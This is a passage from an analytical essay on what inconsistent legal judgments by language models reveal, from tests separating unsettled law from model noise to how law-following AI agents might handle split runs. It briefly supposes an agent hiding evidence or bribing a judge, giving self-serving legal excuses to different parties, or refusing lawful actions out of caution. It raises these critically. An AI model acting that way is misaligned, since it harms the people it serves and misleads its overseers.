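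Now suppose a better model flips on only 3% of settled questions, or 24 out of 800, and still flips on 120 unsettled ones. If it flips on a question, the probability that the question is unsettled is 120/144, or 83%. Its flips are much stronger evidence of unsettled law only because it flips less often on settled questions.

The starting percentage matters just as much. The table uses the original model, with flip rates of 60% and 15%.

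| Share of questions that are unsettled | Probability that a question is unsettled after a flip | After 20 matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (perhaps routine tax returns) | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 80% (perhaps appeals with a dissent) | 94% | 65% |

If a model gave different answers about the same tax return, the inconsistency would probably come from the model rather than the law. A legal question that divided the judges on appeal would probably be unsettled even if the model always gave the same answer.

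A researcher needs many settled questions to show that a model rarely flips on them. If the true flip rate were 3%, she would have about a 5% chance of seeing no flips on 99 questions, so seeing none on a dozen is weak evidence that the rate is low. The settled questions should also be as long and complicated as the disputed ones. For example, she could take a question that divided the lower courts until the Supreme Court answered it, and test the model with and without that answer.

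If the model changes its answer about equally often on settled and disputed questions, those changes carry no information about whether the law is settled. If it changes its answer much more often on the disputed questions, the cause could be the unsettled law, but disputed questions may also involve less familiar precedents.

### Changing only what the law ignores

The next test varies details that cannot legally affect the result, such as the parties' names or the order of their arguments. If these changes shift a model's answers in one direction, as the word "not" in the question did for Llama 70B, that is evidence of a fault in the model. But passing the test does not show legal competence, because a model that always convicts would also pass.

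*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs irrelevant changes with relevant ones. In its criminal law tests, the verdict should stay the same if the defendant becomes richer or the facts are reworded. It should change if the killing becomes negligent instead of intentional, or if the facts establish self-defense. The paper reports that existing models react to irrelevant changes and often confuse similar statutes. But one of its scores counts any change of answer after a relevant edit as a success, so researchers should also check that the new answer is correct.

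An irrelevant change can leave the facts of the case unchanged. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) placed multiple-choice legal questions between blocks of irrelevant scenic description, and the models' answers got worse. Typing errors also made them worse. Scenic description is easy to recognize as irrelevant, but people without a lawyer are more likely to include details that only sound important. The researchers suspect such details would do more damage.

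This test should come before any comparison with people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend that order for models that grade text or images. They first check whether a model's scores stay consistent despite typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and compare them with human scores only if the model passes. A model that fails the first check might agree with the lawyers on one wording and contradict them on the next.

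If the model passes both halves of the test and still splits evenly on a question, prompt sensitivity is an unlikely explanation. But the model may not know a relevant precedent, which can cause a split that rewording the question doesn't change.

### Asking a separately trained model

Running a second model can provide evidence that rerunning the first cannot. The invented model described earlier flips on 60% of unsettled questions and 15% of settled ones. If a second model has the same rates, and the two flip independently within each group, both will flip on 72 of the 200 unsettled questions (36%) and 18 of the 800 settled ones (2.25%). The probability that a question is unsettled then rises from 50% when one model flips to 72/90, or 80%, when both do.

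That figure assumes that the two models flip independently on settled questions. If they share gaps in their training, the second might flip on 40% of the settled questions where the first flips, instead of 15%. Its flip would then raise the probability that the law is unsettled only from 50% to 60%. If the second model flips exactly when the first does, its flip adds no evidence.

Two studies give good reason to doubt that different models' errors are independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than less accurate ones.

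Those studies measured shared mistakes, but the calculation depends on whether models *flip* on the same settled questions. Two models can make all the same mistakes and still flip on different questions. The weak correlations in the 500-question test suggest that flips may be less closely related across models than mistakes are, but all of those questions were disputed. A researcher would have to measure the overlap on settled questions.

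She can at least remove one source of dependence, a shared summary, by having different lawyers write one for each model.

### Comparing the model's splits with lawyers' and judges'

If unsettled law causes a model's inconsistent judgments, its answers should vary on questions where lawyers and judges disagree. Several studies have looked for this pattern, with mixed results.

In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) paired about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases with the judges' votes. The judges vote separately on each article of the human rights convention involved in a case, and they were divided on only about 7% of the 17,604 case-article pairs. The researchers trained a small language model, LegalBERT, to predict whether the court would find a violation. It scored 69 out of 100 when the judges were unanimous and 54 when they were divided. Divided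 cases were also harder by a separate measure of how much the facts helped the model predict the outcome.

Within the divided cases, however, the model's difficulty was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had split (correlation −0.07, indistinguishable from zero). The test had only 112 divided votes, and most divided panels of seven had just one dissenter, so there was little variation to detect. The result does not show that models cannot track the degree of disagreement, but it provides no evidence that a model's confidence indicates it.

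Xu and colleagues also tried to bring the model's probabilities closer to the judges' votes. Training it on the votes barely helped. Lowering its confidence on every case reduced the average gap on divided cases from 41 to 28 points but increased it on unanimous cases from 25 to 37, so the improvement on divided cases doesn't show that the model could recognize them.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower task. Two experts in French law read 1,015 passages from court decisions and decided whether each applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They disagreed on 339, and a third expert settled those. The paper's best system produced 66 false positives, 45 of them on disputed passages.

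The connection is weaker than it sounds, because disputed passages also made up more than half of those where the correct answer was no. The system was wrong on 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the others. More worryingly, it was no less confident on the disputed passages, so a user would have had no warning. Floro and colleagues say they cannot establish whether legal ambiguity was the cause. One of the two experts said yes more often than the other (67% against 50%), so some of the disagreement may come from how strictly each applied the instructions.

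*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for newer models. Three people with legal training read a majority opinion and a dissent from each of 110 Supreme Court cases. They answered 14 questions about the judges' outlook, such as whether an opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose, and could choose "hard to say." All ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chose "hard to say" more often on questions where the three readers disagreed.

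But when the researchers gave the same models a summary of each case's facts and asked them the legal question, their answers matched the Court's 91% of the time, even though all 110 cases had a dissent. Zheng and colleagues attribute the agreement mostly to recall, since the decisions were probably in the training data. A model that has memorized the outcome will answer consistently whether or not the law was settled beforehand, so the comparison with judges requires recent or well-disguised cases.

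Judges' splits are also an imperfect measure of unsettled law. At the European court, Xu and colleagues found slightly more disagreement when the state being sued had a strong democratic reputation, and slightly less in the cases that the court designates as most important. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied French child custody appeals, training some models on a single judge's past rulings and another on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge model scored 93 out of 100, against 83 for the general one, which had at least 20 times as much data. French law gives judges very wide discretion over custody, so their personal habits may be deciding questions that the law leaves open. In an area with stricter rules, the same pattern would suggest that some judges were making mistakes.

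If 20 lawyers agree on a legal question and a model's answers split 10 to 10, the split is probably model noise. If the lawyers are also divided, the law is more likely to be unsettled, though the lawyers and the model may all be missing the same precedent.

### Supplying the missing law and facts

A researcher can test most directly whether the uncertainty is epistemic by adding the relevant statutes, precedents and facts to the prompt and asking again. If the answers converge, the earlier disagreement probably came from missing information.

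Experience outside law suggests that giving a model the relevant text often reduces its errors. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the background passages for some of their questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Manrique and colleagues tested models without internet access or other tools, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The models Arbel and Hoffman tested were less accurate when they could not see the contract.

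If verdicts converge after a precedent is added, the model may have learned what the precedent requires, or it may favor whichever side the added text seems to support. To tell these apart, the researcher can add a precedent of similar length that sounds relevant but does not apply. If the model is following what precedent requires, its verdicts should not change. The researcher should also include the best authorities for both sides, because citing cases for only one side can make an open question look settled.

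Missing facts need slightly different treatment. If one run assumes that the events happened before a reform and another assumes they happened after it, the researcher can write two versions of the question, each with a date. If the runs then all agree on each version, but the two versions get opposite answers, this would show that the original question was incomplete and would be no evidence that the law was unsettled.

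If the split persists after all this, either the law is unsettled or the model cannot use what it has read.

### Repeating the question with stronger models

Later models may be able to use legal materials that earlier ones could not. If inconsistent judgments on a set of questions disappear as models improve, while the law stays the same, the earlier models' weakness probably caused them. If they persist through several generations of models, unsettled law becomes a better explanation.

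Stronger models are not necessarily fairer, though. In simulated judging, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found no connection between a model's size or release date and how fairly it treated the parties, and models with more accurate predictions were often more biased. More random sampling made the models less consistent but sometimes less biased. A newer model may therefore give the same verdict every time partly because it has a firmer bias.

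Even an excellent reader may give the same answer every time to an open question, and forcing a model to name a winner hides that the question is open. The researcher should also ask the model whether the law permits a decision for either side. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that, for some models, uncertainty stated in words identified incomplete questions better than uncertainty inferred from the consistency of their answers. Such statements need checking against questions with known answers, because GPT-5.6 judged its own confidence about the dice so badly.

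### Asking lawyers to assess both sides

Finally, lawyers can read the strongest opinion for each side and decide whether a court could properly adopt each one. This test comes closest to Solum's definition of a hard case, in which a win for either party is legally acceptable. The lawyers should have time to research the law, in case an opinion omits a precedent that defeats it.

As a control, the researcher needs to mix in well-written opinions for the losing side of settled questions. If the lawyers accept those too, they are responding to the quality of the writing. She also needs more than one or two lawyers. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts independently graded 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their grades correlated at 0.70 and typically differed by about two points.

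If most of the lawyers reject one side and cite the same authority, the question is probably settled. If they accept both sides, that is the best available evidence that the question is open, though Dworkin would object that it could still have a right answer.

### The Colorado question from start to finish

Only some of these tests have results so far for the Colorado records question. The judges and the 2024 models described below are real, but Models A, B and C and the panel of ten lawyers are invented.

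The researcher asks Model A the question 100 times and gets 58 answers for the state and 42 for the advertisers. Model A gives conflicting answers to three of 100 settled free-speech questions of similar length. Because this case divided a court, she starts with a 50% probability that the law was unsettled. If Model A gives conflicting answers to 60% of unsettled questions and 3% of settled ones, the probability rises to 95%. But the settled questions included all the main precedents and the Colorado text did not, so the 3% may be far too low for a question like this one.

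She changes the names and reverses the order of the arguments. The state now wins 54 times in one version and 61 in the other, which is within the range of chance. Then she makes a legally important change, so that Colorado bans the lawyers' letters altogether instead of withholding addresses. The advertisers win 97 times out of 100, as they should under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision on Kentucky's ban. Model A's answers seem to depend on the law and not on the names.

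Model B, from another company, splits 47 to 53. The three real models of 2024 were also closely divided. These splits make it somewhat more likely that the law is unsettled, but all the models may be missing the same precedents.

The judges divided two to one, and another federal appeals court struck down a similar California law four years later. The judges had full briefs from both sides, so their disagreement is stronger evidence of unsettled law than the models' disagreement. Still, Judge Tacha and Judge Aldisert began from different lines of precedent, and one of them may have chosen the wrong line.

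The researcher now adds to the question the year 1994, the Supreme Court's 1980 and 1989 decisions on commercial speech, the cases on access to criminal proceedings, and the concession that the county newspaper printed the same information. Model A's answers shift to 88 to 12 for the state, while Model B's stay at 51 to 49. Much of Model A's earlier split evidently came from what the question left out, and the model may have been applying the strict 1980 test. Adding an irrelevant precedent has no effect on either model. But the researcher cannot tell whether Model B is responding to a real gap in the law or failing to account for how the 1989 decision helps the state.

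She then tests Model C, which is stronger than the other two, and it finds for the state all 100 times. But when she asks whether the dispute is familiar, it identifies the Tenth Circuit's decision despite the changed names, so its answers may be unanimous only because it memorized that decision.

Ten First Amendment lawyers then research the law as it stood in 1994 and read the best opinion for each side. Six would accept either opinion, and four would accept only the one for the state.

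Model noise cannot explain all of this, since six lawyers and a divided court also saw merit in both sides. Whether the law was open in 1994 is still uncertain, so the researcher can ask the four lawyers for their reasons. If they point to a precedent that the other six overlooked, she can show it to the six, and all ten may then agree that the state had to win. If the four give more weight to the privacy of the accused, no further document will make the lawyers agree. Hart would then say that the judges had a choice, while Dworkin would say that some of the ten lawyers are mistaken.

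## What inconsistency shows about AI that is meant to follow law

Lawyers can keep disagreeing about the Colorado statute, but an agent in charge of the records has to release the list or refuse. Argument B implies that nobody should give a language model that job. Its premises are that an agent that follows the law answers the same legal question the same way each time, and that language models do not. Its conclusion is that language models cannot follow the law.

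### The premises of Argument B

The first premise is true of settled questions, where one of two opposite answers must be wrong, but not of open questions, where an agent can alternate between two legally acceptable answers without being wrong.

Much of the premise's appeal probably comes from a different idea, that people in the same position deserve the same treatment. A judge who decided two identical cases in opposite ways would attract complaints even if each decision was defensible on its own.

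Following the law also rarely means perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that AI agents should be barred from every action they predict may be unlawful. It can be hard to predict how a law will apply, and legal systems may need some disobedience to develop. They also think it matters much more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. Most people would call a driver who speeds twice a year law-abiding, but not an accountant who commits fraud twice a year.

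The second premise is true only of some models on some questions. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time to most of the 500 disputed questions, though models do sometimes vary on questions with a known answer, such as what a contract contains. The premise is also about answers, while the law mostly regulates actions. An agent that considers an action legal in 12 runs and illegal in 8 will still behave consistently if it is instructed to refuse whenever there is serious doubt.

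Even if both premises were true, they would show only that today's models do not follow the law. They would not support the conclusion that AI cannot follow it.

Even so, when a model gives different answers to the same settled legal question across runs, some of them must be wrong. The split therefore gives a minimum error rate for an agent that acts on a single run, and an employer can compare that minimum with the error rate of human staff.

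### Correct, acceptable and predictable

An agent's legal answers can meet three different standards:

- *Correctness*: where the law requires one answer, the agent gives it.
- *Acceptability*: where the law allows several answers, the agent gives one of them.
- *Predictability*: people can tell in advance what the agent will do and plan accordingly.

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. A tenant reports a dripping tap, and the agent proposes to send a plumber the next morning, with 16 hours' notice. Across many such cases with identical relevant facts, the agent goes ahead in 60% and waits another day in 40%.

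If a statute requires 24 hours' notice for non-urgent repairs, the agent breaks the law in the 60% of cases where it gives only 16 hours, and it fails the standard of correctness. If the statute instead requires only "reasonable" notice, and there are good legal arguments on both sides about whether 16 hours is enough, the same 60 to 40 split passes the standard of acceptability because neither choice is clearly illegal. The agent fails the standard of predictability under both statutes, since tenants don't know whether to expect a plumber at nine.

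An agent that always sent the plumber after 16 hours would be predictable, but it would violate the first statute every time.

Choosing an acceptable result protects an agent less than it protects a judge. A judge's choice between two acceptable results normally decides the dispute, but after the agent chooses, a court may still rule that 16 hours was too short, and the company will have to pay. Waiting a day avoids that risk for a dripping tap, but would not for a burst pipe if the law also required prompt repairs.

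Government agents face a further difficulty because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, American courts set aside decisions by federal agencies that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." If the landlord were a federal housing agency, a court might well find it arbitrary to treat identical tenants differently for no reason, even if either decision would be lawful on its own. For such an agent, the first premise of Argument B is nearly true even where the law is open.

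### How an agent should treat unclear law

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may face cases in which the law is genuinely indeterminate. They compare two approaches to such cases but leave the question of how the agent should decide them to further research.

In the first approach, the agent relies on its own reading of the legal materials. They worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that agents ready to act on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. In the second, which they find more appealing, the agent predicts how a court would rule. This ties its decisions to a human institution that already has the authority to settle disputes over unclear law. The choice of approach can affect the answer, because models apply legal rules somewhat less rigidly when asked to predict a judge's decision than when asked to make the decision themselves.

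Prediction also makes inconsistency easier to manage, because a prediction can be a probability. An agent that finds the 16 hours' notice legal on one run and illegal on the next looks erratic. If it put the risk of illegality at 45% on the first run and 52% on the second, it would be fairly consistent. The developer could tell it to refuse any action with a risk above 20%, and it would refuse on both runs. The agent would still treat actions with a risk of about 20% differently from run to run. But if the developer set the limit where acting and refusing have equal expected harm, those differences would do little damage on average.

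Predicting court rulings may not work for the many rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent must also exclude its own power to influence the outcome from its prediction. If it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon, it could correctly predict that a court would never punish its principal, but that would not make the action legal.

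Federal judges face a similar limit when they apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive. They predict how the state's highest court would rule, which lawyers call an "*Erie* guess" after a Supreme Court case. They can study the state court's past reasoning but cannot consider that one of its members is easy to bribe.

Someone also has to check that an agent is honestly trying to follow the law and not just finding excuses. Reading its reasoning may not be enough. The models in the 500-question test could write a sound opinion for either side, and University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports the law professor Eric Posner's warning that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. One possible check is to ask the same legal question for the other party. If the agent tells landlords that 16 hours is enough and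 tells tenants that it is not, it is probably making excuses. An agent without that bias might give each answer about as often to landlords as to tenants.

A court ruling would affect these agents differently from human officials. If a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent read a statute, one eccentric or mistaken decision would spread to all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Random selection would stop litigants from choosing a sympathetic judge, but the outcome could still depend a good deal on which judges were drawn, as Copus and Hübert found in one federal appeals court.

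### Making rules easier to read the same way

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) discusses whether an AI agent meant to follow law should be a textualist, who follows the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, who reads them in light of the law's aims. Judges disagree about this too, but each decides relatively few cases, whereas a developer's choice would apply to every copy of the agent.

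*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems around legal methods as well as legal rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested two such methods for reducing inconsistent readings, using 56 rules for chatbots adapted from principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models.

Five open-weight models first judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," the figure was over 85%. This is unsurprising because it is hard to say whether help with a spreadsheet, for example, indicates that desire.

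The first method was to tell all five models to interpret the rule in the same way. The researchers tried 12 strategies based on how courts interpret statutes, including a narrow one that resembles textualism and a broad one that resembles purposivism. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the models usually disagreed less when they shared a strategy than when they had none. For some rules most strategies reduced disagreement, but for others only a few did.

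This makes the models more consistent but does not show that they are right. The narrow and broad strategies sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same reply, and when they do, whoever chooses the strategy decides the verdict.

The second method was to rewrite the rule. One model judged replies using each of the 12 strategies, and another proposed new wordings to bring the 12 verdicts closer together. The table shows the average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations for three of the five rewritten rules. A score of 0 means all 12 verdicts agreed, and 1 means they split evenly.

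| Original rule: the reply must... | Disagreement | Rewritten rule: the reply must... | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

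Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. But the first rule in the table changed in an important way, from a duty to oppose torture to a ban on endorsing it. A reply giving only a soup recipe, for example, satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Few ordinary conversations concern torture, so this change may explain much of the improvement.

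The researchers tried to preserve the original meaning, and one version of their method penalized wordings that changed many characters. This penalty offers limited protection, since adding the word "not" changes very few characters but reverses a rule. Greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to prefer ambiguity.

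A legislature, unlike an agent that has to follow a statute, can change the wording. Before passing a law that requires landlords to give "reasonable notice" before entering to make repairs, lawmakers could ask several models to apply the draft to a hundred repairs and see where the answers diverge. They might then decide to require 24 hours' notice, which would settle the case of a dripping tap but would need an exception for burst pipes.

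### Applying clear law

A law-following agent has to be consistent, but it also has to ignore facts that should not affect its decision, such as how sympathetic a defendant is. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the federal judges were influenced by it. The researchers tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

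A later experiment tested language models on the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges. The main question was which state's law applied. Some American states decide this by a rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard, such as applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges' decisions were inconsistent and contained some errors, while the models were completely consistent and made no mistakes. The models did equally well with the rule and the standard. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but that difference could be due to chance.

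These results are direct evidence against the conclusion of Argument B. They show that a model can repeatedly apply a clear rule correctly, even when the losing side deserves sympathy.

The results for the standard are harder to interpret because a standard deliberately leaves room for judgment. The researchers concede that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of that discretion. A model that reaches the same result every time under a standard may be treating it as a rule, so its consistency doesn't show that the law required that result.

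It is also debatable whether ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o a better decision-maker. Posner and Saran think it is a strength that the judges were willing to depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They take the fact that GPT-4o decided like law students as one sign that it did worse than the judges, since most people would not want law students on the bench. This argument is not conclusive, because the students may have been right on this occasion.

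The qualities of a good judge may not suit an AI agent. If a judge bends a rule out of sympathy, the losing party can appeal, but an agent that does the same may transfer the money before anyone has time to appeal. An agent would also be dangerous if it refused illegal orders but made exceptions for likable employers.

Following a statute's text strictly can also produce the wrong legal result. An agent that followed only the wording of New York's statute on wills would have let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, but the court in *Riggs v. Palmer* held that the law did not allow this. Both experiments also gave the model the legal question directly, whereas an agent scheduling plumbers has to notice that sending one tomorrow raises a legal question.

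### Law as a constraint when some of it is open

If the strong indeterminacy thesis is true, a skilled lawyer can justify any result in any case. An agent could then find a respectable legal argument for breaking into a hospital's computers, and an instruction to refuse illegal orders would rule out nothing. An agent that predicted court decisions would still have limits, because judges are often predictable, as critical scholars like Singer accept, but it would be following the judges' politics and habits rather than the law.

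That would undermine much of the case for using law to constrain AI. Lawfare lists several advantages of law over moral principles as a guide for agents, including that democratic institutions make it, it is usually more precise, and it has established procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning. If the strong thesis were true, only the procedures would be left. But few scholars accept that thesis, and the law clearly forbids breaking into the hospital's computers, just as it clearly allowed Ben's afternoon at the beach.

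On the weak thesis, the law rules out many actions, probably including most of the worst, and leaves others open. When the law leaves a choice open, something else has to guide the agent, such as the wishes of the person it works for, a company policy or a court's later ruling. Inconsistency in these cases is not evidence that the law has failed to constrain the agent, as long as the agent never does what the law clearly forbids.

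How much protection this offers depends on where the open cases are. Criminal law is relatively promising, because American courts can strike down criminal statutes that are too vague to guide behavior. Constitutional law is much less promising, because it has many open questions. Yet the Constitution constrains government power, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest for agents that exercise that power, as in the Colorado records office example.

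Agents may also receive more borderline orders than a random sample of legal questions would suggest, because someone who wants an agent to do something illegal has a good reason to describe it as arguably legal.

### Responding when the runs disagree

Suppose the property company's agent analyzes the plumber question 20 times. It concludes that 16 hours' notice is legal in 12 runs and illegal in 8, and nobody yet knows why the runs disagree. The developer needs a policy for such splits.

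Fixing the random seed, so that the software repeats the same random choices, only hides the variation. If the law requires one answer and the model gives it in 70% of its runs, the fixed version has a 70% chance of being right every time and a 30% chance of being wrong every time, so the expected error rate is still 30%. Tenants with otherwise identical cases may still be treated differently, because their names and addresses change the text of the prompt. A fixed seed does help an investigator reproduce a particular decision.

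Taking the majority answer from repeated runs can improve correctness, but only when the model is usually right. If each of 11 independent runs has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, the majority will be right only 8% of the time. An open question has no single correct answer for the majority to find, and reporting only the majority answer hides the minority view from the user.

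Majority voting also ignores the consequences of a mistake. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, describes a similar problem for a judge who knows all the facts, laws and theories of judging but is unsure which theory is right. Cox's examples include Justice Scalia, who believed in reading the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it but could not imagine upholding a law that imposed flogging. Cox argues that it can be irrational for a judge to follow the theory she thinks most likely to be correct, because the theories may disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

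Suppose the judge is 60% confident in a theory on which the case is a minor technical matter and the wrong decision would do 1 unit of harm. She gives a 40% chance to another theory, on which the opposite decision is right and the wrong one would be a serious injustice, doing 10 units of harm. Following the more likely theory has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10, or 4 units. Following the other has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 units. She should therefore follow the less likely theory.

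The example assumes that both theories measure harm in the same units. Cox regards comparing harm across theories as one of the hardest parts of the problem and does not claim to have solved it. She also observes that judges widely agree about the outcome of ordinary cases, so the difficulty arises only in some cases. A model's split is not a reliable measure of confidence, so a developer should not simply read 12 to 8 as 60% confidence.

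Even a rough version of this reasoning supports the cautious reading for the dripping tap. If the agent waits unnecessarily, the tap drips for another day, but if it wrongly goes ahead, someone enters a tenant's home illegally. The agent should therefore wait, even though most of its runs favored going ahead. This caution reduces the number of illegal actions but does not establish what the law requires.

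A cautious agent will refuse some lawful actions, and its refusals may affect some groups more than others. Participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that an agent might learn to associate men with violent crime and refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman, which could itself break discrimination law. Sometimes no option is cautious, as with the Colorado records, where either response might have been illegal.

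The agent could also report that the question is unresolved. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga propose that legal AI systems should output a definite answer, a set of competing obligations, or a warning that relevant law may be missing. Their example is scientists who use an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect genetic material from marine life, partly in a country's own waters and partly on the high seas.

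One treaty clearly requires notification before collection on the high seas, so the system can give a definite answer on notification. Another requires sharing benefits with the community but does not cover knowledge about genetic material from the high seas. The treaty that does cover the high seas leaves the relationship between the two sets of obligations unresolved, so the system should present both and say that their interaction is contested. The third output matters because even the best of four models found only 53% of the relevant treaty provisions in a 15-question test.

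Reporting that the law does not settle a question makes a model more accurate when the question is open, because that is the true answer. If the question is settled, the report would be a mistake, and one that helps anyone looking for permission. Disagreement between the model's runs is therefore not enough to justify the report. The system that Nanda and colleagues propose looks for conflicts between legal provisions, which are better evidence. They illustrate its three outputs but do not test whether a system would choose the right one.

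Finally, the agent can ask a human. A specialist who can research the question may well know the answer, and the decision is then more likely to be correct. If the law is open, her choice is no more correct than the model's, but she can take responsibility for it and explain it to the people it affects. Posner gave much the same reason for keeping human judges in close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

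It matters which human the agent asks and how it presents the question. The landlord who wants the tap fixed tomorrow is not a neutral judge of whether 16 hours is reasonable. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, note that an ordinary chat window shows one answer and hides how much the others vary. Seeing a single answer, even a bad one, can bias a person's judgment toward it. They recommend displaying many outputs together, which here would mean showing the specialist the reasoning from both the 12 runs and the 8.

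Asking a lawyer about every action would make an agent too slow to be worth using, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognize. A split between runs is a reasonable signal for when to ask, but it misses mistakes the model makes on every run, so the company would also need a lawyer to check a random sample of the unanimous decisions.
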